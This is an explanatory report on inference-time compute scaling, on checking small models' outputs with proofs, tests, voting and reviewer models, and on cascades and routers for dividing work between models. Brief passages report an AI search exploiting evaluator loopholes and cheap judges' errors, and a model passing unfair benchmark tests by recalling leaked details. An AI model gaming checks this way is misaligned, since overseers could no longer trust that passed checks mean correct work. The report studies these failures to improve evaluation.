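The smallest model has by far the highest coverage on GSM8K but the lowest on HumanEval, even though it uses the most compute there. The GSM8K result is harder to use in practice because school mathematics problems, unlike programming tasks, usually don't come with tests that can identify a correct attempt. Some of the correct attempts may also be lucky guesses, since each answer is a number.

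Coverage also grew more slowly than the simple formula predicts, because the problems differ in difficulty. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 7% of the GSM8K problems within four attempts. From that 7%, the formula predicts 69% within 64 attempts, but the model solved 36%.

Amer and colleagues argued that developers can stop training early and let the model make repeated attempts instead. In their main example, an early version of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, trained with 92% less compute, solved at least as many HumanEval problems in eight attempts as the finished model did in one. The finished model did better when both had the same number of attempts. Some of the single-attempt scores also look unreliable as a baseline. One unfinished Pythia model scored 8.5% with one attempt and 6.5% with four, which is impossible if the settings were the same.

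The saving disappears quickly if people use the model. Cutting training compute by 92% saves as much compute as running the model for 2.76 tokens per training token, but making eight attempts instead of one requires seven extra tokens for each token of an ordinary answer. The early version therefore uses less compute overall only until the ordinary answers would have totaled about 39% as many tokens as were used in training. Amer and colleagues' formula allows twice as much use because they assume that a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token, rather than three times.

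### Tests at equal compute

Longer reasoning looks less favourable when the same compute could go to a larger model. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the outputs of a single teacher, Qwen3-235B, and compared them on 18 benchmarks. One version of each model learned from short answers, and the other learned from answers the teacher wrote to the same questions with its reasoning mode on.

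Reasoning models beat models of the same size that gave short answers in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.4%, slightly higher than the 14-billion-parameter model with short answers, which scored 53.6%. But the reasoning models wrote about seven times as much on open-ended tasks, so the small model used roughly one and a half times as much compute as the large one. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning made answers 10 to 15 times longer. The 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.6% on these questions, while a 7-billion-parameter model with short answers scored 79.1% using about a fifth of the compute.

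Boizard and colleagues conclude that at equal compute, a larger model with short answers was usually the best choice or close to it. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. The smallest models often used their extra tokens to repeat the problem or follow dead ends. At every size, wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors, since *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models write more on harder problems. But it does mean that a small model uses much of its compute on wrong answers. Boizard and colleagues tried cutting off long answers to save compute, but the loss in accuracy cancelled out the benefit.

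Developers can use training to reduce the compute a model uses for reasoning. When 25% to 50% of the training examples contained reasoning and the rest were short answers, the models kept most of the gain in accuracy. When the two kinds of example were shuffled together, the models improved at mathematics while their answers stayed short. For a worker model, such training may be more useful than a higher token limit.

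Counting only operations also understates the resources that long reasoning uses, because it ignores memory traffic. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them back for each new one. Suppose a small model has one-fourteenth of a larger model's parameters, with fewer and narrower layers in proportion. It stores about 5.8 times less per token. But if its answer is 14 times as long, it reads back results for 14² = 196 times as many tokens in total, so its memory traffic is about 34 times that of the larger model. With 14 separate attempts of normal length, the traffic is only 2.4 times as large. Including memory traffic therefore makes a single long answer from a small model look much worse, but repeated short attempts only somewhat worse. *Kinetics* (2025) includes this traffic when comparing small and large models.

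Running part of a model twice also increases the compute used per token. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) passed each token through some layers of trained models a second time. Repeating 6 of 24 layers uses 25% more compute per token without adding parameters. They compared each looped model with an identically trained model without the loop, and then with the best other use of the same compute, such as longer answers.

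Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, passed both tests. The loop raised its average score on two mathematics benchmarks from 44.2% to 48.3%. A much simpler change helped more. When the harness stopped the model's reasoning shortly before the token limit, so that it always wrote an answer, the model without the loop reached 54% with no extra compute per token. With this rule applied to both versions, the looped model still scored higher at equal compute, by 57.3% to 54.8%. The loop brought no significant gain at 4 and 9 billion parameters. The benchmarks did leave room for one, since the 9-billion model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4-billion model on the harder ones. These results concern loops that developers add after pre-training with little extra compute. Models that learn to use a loop during large-scale pre-training do benefit from it.

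The optimistic and sceptical results differ mostly because the studies compare different things. Snell and colleagues used a verifier trained for the task, counted the saved training compute, and tested competition mathematics, where a model often needs several tries rather than more facts. Boizard and colleagues gave their models no verifier and included many questions where long reasoning adds little. Amer and colleagues gave one model eight attempts and the other only one, and Sukthanker and Cameron show how such an uneven comparison can credit one model with a gain that the other could also have had. The most favourable case for a small worker is a subtask that it can sometimes solve and whose result can be checked reliably with little compute.

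### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of inference

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that much of the progress in AI likely comes from running models for longer, which could keep the best systems expensive to use. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raised accuracy about half as much when spent on reinforcement learning, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more of this training.

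According to Ord, developers could make such increases because they started from very little reinforcement learning, but they will soon be unable to continue. Most further gains from this method would then require many more reasoning tokens, which developers would have to pay for with every request.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a February newsletter article, accepts much of this argument, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that this makes new, harder tasks expensive at first. But it expects the cost of any fixed capability to fall by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive,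 so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold at a yearly rate. If a task costs $50,000 today, a tenfold yearly fall would bring it to $500 in two years.

The article also gives reasons to doubt the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from only a few points. In another study, performance rose more than twice as steeply with compute under one reinforcement learning method as under another, so better methods could change the ratio considerably. But the article also gives reasons why its own estimate of falling costs may be too optimistic. Models trained on a larger model's outputs do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, and below some size a model may never become a capable agent.

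Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks, which a person would also charge more for. Rising bills therefore do not always mean that a model needs more compute for the same work. To account for this, a reply to Ord from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the cost of using AI with the cost of paying a human for the same task. The ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen across successive frontier models, measured on the longest tasks each could complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks still doubled about every three months when AI spending was limited to one thirty-second of the human cost.

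Ord and Epoch AI are partly discussing different costs. Ord is concerned with the cost of the newest capabilities, while Epoch AI's main evidence is about the cost of capabilities that already exist. Both can be right, which would fit the two opposite cost trends that Gundlach and colleagues measured. They still disagree about how much further reinforcement learning can improve models without longer outputs, and there is too little public data to settle that.

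### Rules based on training compute

Some rules use training compute to judge how capable a model is. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. With enough inference compute, a model below this threshold can perform like one above it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that using 10 times as much inference compute often improves performance by the same amount as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute.

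Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for this effect in recent models. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, and the best trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14. The difference in compute used to run the models is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token.

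In every period that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss allow a closer comparison. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is therefore unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁷ just by reasoning for longer. However, the data don't include repeated attempts, which do the most to make up for a model's smaller size where solutions are easy to check.

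Extra inference compute thus seems to weaken a threshold on training compute by a factor of about ten on many tasks. Better algorithms and data weaken it too. The two estimates by Ho and colleagues suggest that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year. At that rate it falls tenfold in about 15 to 25 months and keeps falling, so a fixed threshold would need regular revision even if nobody ran models for longer.

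The cost of extra inference also limits how many people can use a model this way. Villalobos and Atkinson expect companies to sell cheap versions widely and to keep more capable, compute-heavy versions for a few customers or for their own research. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences depend on whether developers use the compute to serve outside users or to train models inside the company. A developer using it for training could let a model reason at great length, train a successor of similar size to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla finds that falling inference costs make this easier, but outsiders cannot tell from public data whether companies do it. A regulator who tests a model with only as many tokens as ordinary customers pay for could therefore underestimate what its developer can do with it.

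## How can a smaller model's output be checked from outside?

An external check identifies which of a small model's outputs are correct without relying on the model's own assessment of them. The check can pass a wrong output (a false accept) or turn away a correct one (a false reject). Wrong outputs here are the small model's mistakes, not attempts to deceive.

### The chance that an accepted output is right

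Suppose 20% of a worker's outputs are right, and a check passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 are right and 190 of these pass. The other 800 are wrong and 40 of them pass. The lead model receives 230 outputs, of which 83% are right. With p for the worker's success rate, t for the rate at which right outputs pass and f for the false-accept rate, the general formula is

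chance that an accepted output is right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If the worker succeeds only 2% of the time, the same check passes 19 right outputs and 49 wrong ones, so only 28% of what the lead receives is right. This share is lower than before because more of the outputs being checked are wrong. The table shows the result for several workers and checks, with t = 95% throughout.

| Worker's success rate | Right after a check with f = 5% | Right with f = 1% | Right with f = 0.1% |
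|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 2% | 28% | 66% | 95% |

A weaker worker therefore needs a stricter check. Getting back to 83% with the 2% worker would require cutting the false-accept rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

If a fraction p of outputs are right, and a check accepts a fraction t of the right outputs and f of the wrong ones, it accepts p/(1 − p) × t/f right outputs for each wrong one. The ratio t/f therefore measures how strict the check is. Halving t lowers this ratio as much as doubling f, and also requires more attempts. False rejects lower the quality of accepted outputs unless f is zero. A check must also use less compute than the lead model would need to do the work itself, and kinds of check differ as much in compute as in strictness.

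### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, follows from the axioms and earlier results. If it accepts a proof, the theorem holds as stated, so f is practically zero. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. It can also reject a sound proof, for instance by running out of time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, consider such rejections less of a problem because the model can try again.

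Running the checker usually takes little computing. The hard part is writing a proof in a form it can process, which still can't be done for many proofs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) had to use three levels of checking on one family of problems. They were looking for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described below, proposed constructions, and a second system, Deep Think, derived and proved formulas for their sizes.

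In three dimensions, the team could compare a formula with the actual sizes for several prime numbers, which made it likely that the proof was correct. To be certain, they had a third system, AlphaProof, translate one of the proofs into Lean. That worked only because the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained every step it needed. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

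### Program tests and the retry ceiling

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, which shows whether the program works on those inputs. Running them often takes seconds, much less than writing the program again, but somebody has to write them first. If the lead model writes them for every subtask, the tokens it generates add to the compute that delegation requires.

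A program can pass its tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover. Stroebl and colleagues looked at programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but failed a more extensive set of tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. In Moghe and Chin's grid puzzles, the solved examples served as tests, and some programs reproduced all of them with an arithmetic trick that failed on the new grid.

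Trying again doesn't remove such errors. For a single task with fixed p, t and f, the harness can discard rejected outputs until one passes, but the formula still gives the chance that the accepted output is right. For the worker with a 20% success rate, that chance is 83%, however many attempts it takes. If a larger model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, the worker can't match it under this check, even with unlimited compute.

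Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each of several models on HumanEval, and 50 per task on MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. They accepted the programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were right. Models that were weaker on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For several models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

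Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. The formula predicts the same pattern without this assumption, because weaker models submit more wrong programs, so more of them pass even if the pass rate for wrong programs is the same for every model. The ceiling is real under either explanation, but which one is right matters to anyone who wants to estimate f once and reuse it for another worker.

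Retries look even worse when the tasks vary in difficulty. For example, a worker might face 100 tasks, with a 90% chance of solving each of 50 and a 1% chance of solving each of the other 50, and have its output tested by a check with t = 95% and f = 5%.

| Attempts per task | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 94% |
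| Unlimited | 58 | 42 | 58% |

The worker finishes the easy tasks almost at once, so later attempts go mostly to tasks it can hardly ever solve. Retrying gains about 15 right outputs and lets in about 40 wrong ones. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, the tasks divided into easy and hard for the models in much the same way. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even with free compute. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. For Code Llama and some others, though, errors built up more slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

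The experiment used short functions and models that are now old. Much of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would raise the ceiling considerably. The wrong programs that passed were also harder to read than the correct ones. For example, they broke the prompt's naming rules more often. Whoever maintains the code therefore has to deal with both the errors and the poor readability.

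### How often tests reject correct programs

OpenAI has found that tests often reject correct programs, even when experts have already reviewed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues had assumed that their tests never do this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 500 real software bugs described earlier, which experts had selected from 1,699 candidates, partly to remove unfair tests. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

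The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. This rate doesn't apply to the whole set of 500, because the audit covered problems that a model had trouble with, but those 82 alone are 16% of the set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so many valid solutions failed before their behavior was tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

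A fault of this kind can make t nearly zero for one task while the average across all tasks still looks good. More attempts at that task then only use more compute. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether a check ever rejects every right answer in practice, and the check in the get_annotation example comes close. When work is delegated, the lead may also spend compute on redoing work that was already correct, as with the correct code that the checks rejected in Jain's study of delegation.

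GPT-5.2 passed these unfair tests on 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, including the name of the option that the tests required. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their published fixes. A score on this benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of p for a company whose code no model has seen.

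OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Model-based agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

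The second audit also looked at tests that check too little, which cause false accepts. The agents named this as the problem in 4.1% of all the tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. These figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong program that passes leaves no such record.

Neither audit gives a general error rate for tests, because programmers had written most of these tests to confirm a specific change and the benchmarks then applied them to other people's solutions. A lead that writes its own tests can avoid part of the problem by putting every name and behaviour the tests require into the worker's brief. But tests written by models can have their own faults, which Stroebl and colleagues did not study.

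### Looking up quoted evidence

Most work with documents has no test suite. If the task is to find something in a text, the lead can ask the worker to support each claim with an exact quotation, and the harness can search the source for that quotation. Delegent, a delegation system, uses this kind of lookup.

A match shows that the quoted words are in the document, and a long invented quotation will almost never match by accident. But a match doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. A worker might accurately quote a contract's 30-day notice period but overlook a later clause that extends it to 90 days. The check also can't find relevant passages that the worker missed. When it rejects a genuine quotation, the cause is usually a trivial difference, such as a line break or typographic quotation mark, which the harness can remove before it compares the texts.

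The search uses no model tokens. If the lead then reads 500 tokens around the quotation to judge whether it supports the claim, it reads 0.5% of a 100,000-token document. This saves a lot of reading when a claim depends on one passage. If the claim is that something is absent from the document, there is no passage to quote, so the lead would have to read the whole document to confirm it.

### Agreement among attempts

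When there is no test or source to check against, the harness can have the worker answer the same question several times, then take the most common answer or accept an answer only if the attempts agree. This measures how consistent the model is. The chosen answer is right only if the model's wrong answers are more scattered than its right ones.

Suppose a worker is right 40% of the time, and the harness accepts an answer if two independent attempts agree. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities, 98% of accepted answers are right, though only 16% of pairs agree. If half of the wrong answers are the same mistake, only 64% of accepted answers are right. Agreement is a strong check on an open numerical question with many possible wrong answers, but a weak one when a question has a common mistake or only a few possible answers.

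Moghe and Chin's agents often settled on the same wrong rule for a puzzle, so their harness merged all programs that predicted the same new grid into one candidate instead of counting votes. This kept a common mistake from crowding out a correct solution that only one agent had found.

Voting requires a full answer for each vote, and the benefit soon levels off. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on four collections of mathematics and exam problems. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and the most common of 100 answers was right 72.2% of the time. A perfect check would have picked a right answer from the 100 for 91.9% of the questions. Voting is hard to use for reports or long programs because two outputs are almost never identical.

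### Review by another model

A second model can read almost any output and give a verdict. Some reviewers are ordinary language models told to judge answers, and others are reward models trained to score them. Reviewing can take less compute than redoing the work because the reviewer mostly reads rather than writes. But approval only shows that the output looks right to the reviewer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers often accept wrong answers and can favour answers that are long, appear in a certain position, or were written by the reviewing model itself.

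Review should work best where checking an answer takes less computation than finding it. For example, multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorisation is easier than finding the factors. A model that doesn't know an obscure fact has no such shortcut when it judges another model's answer. In the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, the model could often produce a right answer but couldn't reliably recognise it, so having it verify its own 100 answers and choose among them did no better than taking the first one.

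The SWE-bench Pro audit gives some evidence about reviewing agents that can run programs and inspect files. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task, so the agents seem to have raised few false alarms. But they reported tests with too little coverage less than half as often as the engineers did. If that holds elsewhere, a model that reviews a worker's code may overlook the same cases the tests miss.

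Several weak reviewers can do better than one. Suppose a reviewer passes 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio t/f of 2.7. With the 20% worker, only 40% of the accepted outputs are right. If three such reviewers make independent errors and an output must pass all three, their ratios multiply to 19 and the share rises to 83%. This combined check is as strict as the one at the start of this section, but it rejects about half of the right outputs. If all three reviewers make the same errors, the combined check is no better than a single reviewer.

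Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, applies this idea to 33 reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. Every reviewer scores each of the 100 answers to a question.
2. Weaver converts the scores to a common form, turns them into accept or reject votes, and drops the least reliable reviewers.
3. It estimates how accurate each remaining reviewer is.
4. It weights the votes by these accuracies and chooses the answer that is most likely to be right.

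The third step is the difficult one because nobody has marked the answers. Weaver assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent once it is known whether an answer is right. The rate at which two reviewers both accept an answer is then

p × t₁ × t₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

The scores show how often each pair of reviewers agrees, and a marked sample of 1% of the questions gives an estimate of p. Weaver searches for the values of t and f that best fit all the pairs.

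| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect check | 91.9% |

Weaver closes about 80% of the gap between taking the first answer and using a perfect check, while a simple average of reviewers hardly helps. Weighting the reviewers matters because they differ greatly in accuracy. Adding more reviewers brings diminishing gains, which suggests that their errors are not really independent, especially on hard questions. On a very difficult competition set with few right answers, Weaver had trouble finding them, as the formula predicts for a low p. Weaver also always returns an answer. A lead model that delegates work must also be able to detect when every answer is wrong, and these results don't measure that.

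The full method takes a lot of compute. Processing one question took 35.35 × 10¹⁸ operations with all the reviewers and 1.01 × 10¹⁸ with a small substitute, a 400-million-parameter model trained to reproduce Weaver's combined verdicts. The substitute adds only 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers, so writing them must account for nearly all of the second figure. Full review therefore took about 34 times as much compute as writing the answers. The substitute kept about 98% of the full method's accuracy, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained it on 80% of the questions in a set and tested it on the rest, so it may do less well on a new kind of task.

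Weaver reached 70.0% using answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and reviewers no larger than that. This was slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter model's first answer. But writing 100 answers with the small model takes about 11 times as much arithmetic as writing one answer of the same length with the large one, not counting the review, so someone who already has access to the large model would do better to use it.

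### AlphaEvolve: cheap proposals and an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve combines a cheap model with a much stricter check. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and gives it a score. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
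2. A language model reads them with their scores and proposes a change.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The program goes into the database with its score, and promising ones become the starting points for later rounds.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, writes many of the proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds better ones. Neither model selects which programs are kept. To save computing, the evaluator can start with small, easy tests and run the more demanding ones only on programs that pass. A single evaluation can still take around 100 hours of processor time.

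AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to whole or half numbers before scoring it, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

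Georgiev and colleagues tested how much the proposing model matters by comparing a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a simple problem about functions, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was still the cheapest way to beat the best published result, at a total cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem related to Kakeya sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that sometimes used cheap models could do better than runs that used only the best ones, perhaps because a weaker model's suggestions add variety.

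Making twice as many calls also means running twice as many evaluations. If the cheap model costs a twentieth as much per call, it saves money only if an evaluation costs less than about 90% of a call to the strong model. The few dollars cover only the language models, not the evaluations, so the savings could disappear on problems where each evaluation takes hours. For problems with fast evaluators, open models may be enough. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, although the two systems ran on different budgets.

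An automatic evaluator can also accept wrong outputs, and a search through thousands of programs is likely to find them. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes required a function to be positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points. The search then found functions that were positive at those points but not between them. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. Some evaluators relied on answers from cheap language models, and the search also exploited those models' mistakes.

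Writing a good evaluator is therefore a large part of the work. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but they chose problems where mathematics already defines what counts as a better solution. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts took many months to work out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A buyer can spread that work over thousands of cheap attempts at one valuable problem, but not over a subtask that comes up only once.

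## How can work be divided between a large and a small model?

AlphaEvolve's division of labour needs an automatic evaluator, which most work doesn't have. Developers have built several other designs, which differ in which model assigns the work, which model writes the answer and at what stage the work is checked.

| Design | Who assigns the work | Who writes the answer | Where the check sits |
|---|---|---|---|
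| Cascade | A rule applied to the small model's answer | The small model, or the large one if the check rejects that answer | Between the two models |
| Router | A trained selector that sees only the question | The selected model | Nowhere, unless the harness adds one |
| Speculative decoding | A fixed rule | Both models, token by token | In the large model, which tests every drafted token |
| Lead and worker | The large model | The large model | In the large model, which reads the worker's report |
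| Advisor | The small model, which asks when it needs help | The small model | Nowhere, unless the harness adds one |
| Small orchestrator | A small model trained for this job | The small model | In training, which rewards only correct results |

### Cascades

In a cascade, the small model answers first and only doubtful cases go to a larger one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built one from commercial models. It works like this:

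1. The harness sends the question to the first model on a list, usually a cheap one.
2. A scoring program reads the question and the answer and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliable the answer is.
3. If the score is above the threshold for that model, the harness returns the answer. Otherwise it sends the question to the next model on the list.

The scoring program is a text classifier much smaller than any of the language models. Chen and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers. They then used an optimiser to find the models, their order and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy within a set average cost.

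In the main example, the models read headlines from a set of 10,000 and judged whether the price of gold was going up, down or neither. The cascade sent each headline first to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise, the headline went to J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and then to GPT-4 if J1-L's score was also too low. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything, and accuracy was 1.5% higher. A cascade can be more accurate than its best model because different models make different mistakes. For about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a much cheaper model was right.

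Chen and colleagues report cutting costs by up to 98% while matching the accuracy of the best single model. These savings depend on prices from March 2023, when GPT-4's input tokens cost 150 times as much as GPT-J's. A choice among a few labels is also easier to score than a long report or a program.

The average cost of a two-model cascade follows from the procedure. Every question incurs the cost of the small model and the check, and only the rejected ones incur the cost of the large model:

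expected cost = small model + check + (1 − acceptance rate) × large model

This is less than the cost of the large model alone if

acceptance rate > (small model + check) ÷ large model

Suppose again that the large model costs $1 per attempt and the small one 5 cents. If a check costs 3 cents, the cascade breaks even when it accepts 8% of the small model's answers. If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it accepts 58% of all answers. The large model handles the other 42%, so the average cost is 5 + 3 + 42 = 50 cents. If the check costs 40 cents instead, perhaps because a large model does it, the break-even rate rises to 45%. The cascade then costs 87 cents at 58% acceptance. On harder questions, where the check accepts only 30%, the cascade costs $1.15, so the large model alone would be cheaper.

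The cascade must also be accurate enough. It differs from the large model only where the check accepts the small model's answer. In the example, 54 of every 58 accepted answers (93%) are right, so the cascade is less accurate than the large model if the large model would get more than 93% of those questions right. This is quite possible, since the accepted questions tend to be the easy ones.

In *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), the small model answers a question about a text. The harness then gives the same model the text, the question and the answer, and asks it several times whether the answer is correct. The share of "correct" verdicts is the confidence score, so the method needs no trained scoring program. In one example, Llama 2 13B answered that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank tea in 1990, then judged that answer incorrect because the text didn't mention that year.

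This is not an external check, and Aggarwal and colleagues accept that such verdicts are often wrong, especially on reasoning problems. They therefore chose tasks in which the model can compare its answer with a text. The simplest version of AutoMix uses a fixed threshold. A more elaborate version treats the score as unreliable evidence of how well each model would do on the question. It learns from as few as 50 examples which scores go with which results, and then chooses the action with the highest expected value of

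performance − λ × cost

where λ is the weight the user gives to cost. This version can keep the small model's answer when neither model is likely to succeed, because asking the large one would only add to the bill. In tests with five models and five datasets, Aggarwal and colleagues report that AutoMix cut the cost by more than half at comparable performance.

They also propose a useful baseline for any such system: sending randomly chosen questions to the large model. This gets some of the extra performance for some of the extra cost, so a check or selector is only worth having if it gains more performance per dollar than that.

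### Routers

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. If it sends 58% of the questions in the example to the small model, the average cost is 45 cents instead of 50, because no question goes to both models or through a check. Routing also avoids the delay of a second attempt. But the router must predict from the question alone whether the small model will succeed, and nothing in the design catches a wrong answer.

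*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) splits the choice of model into two steps. A trained predictor estimates the probability that a strong model's answer to a question would beat a weak model's. The router then sends the question to the strong model if this probability reaches a threshold. A higher threshold saves more money but lowers quality, and the user can change the threshold without retraining the predictor.

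The training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. After cleaning, about 65,000 comparisons of 64 models remained. Each pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1% of them on average, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by rank and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They also added exam questions with known answers and about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost about $700. The four predictors they tried ranged from a lookup of similar past questions to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

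To measure a router, they ask how much of the gap between the two models it recovers:

gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score − weak model's score)

In one example with GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B, a router had to send about 37% of calls to GPT-4 to recover half the performance gap between the two models. A random router would need to send 50%. Ong and colleagues report that their routers cut costs by more than half on public benchmarks with little loss of quality, and that they still worked with pairs of models not in the training data.

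*IPR* (2025) describes an earlier router, Hybrid LLM by Ding and colleagues (2024), which uses a small text classifier to separate easy questions from hard ones. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) lists Hybrid LLM's results when 40% of the questions go to the smaller model. An automatic quality score did not fall when the router chose between Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and fell by 2.9% when it chose between the 13-billion model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. By the 2N rule, though, routing between the two Llama 2 models saves only about 18% of the compute, because the smaller one still takes more than half as much arithmetic as the larger one. Ong and colleagues also write that Ding's team tested the router only on questions from the same collection as its training data.

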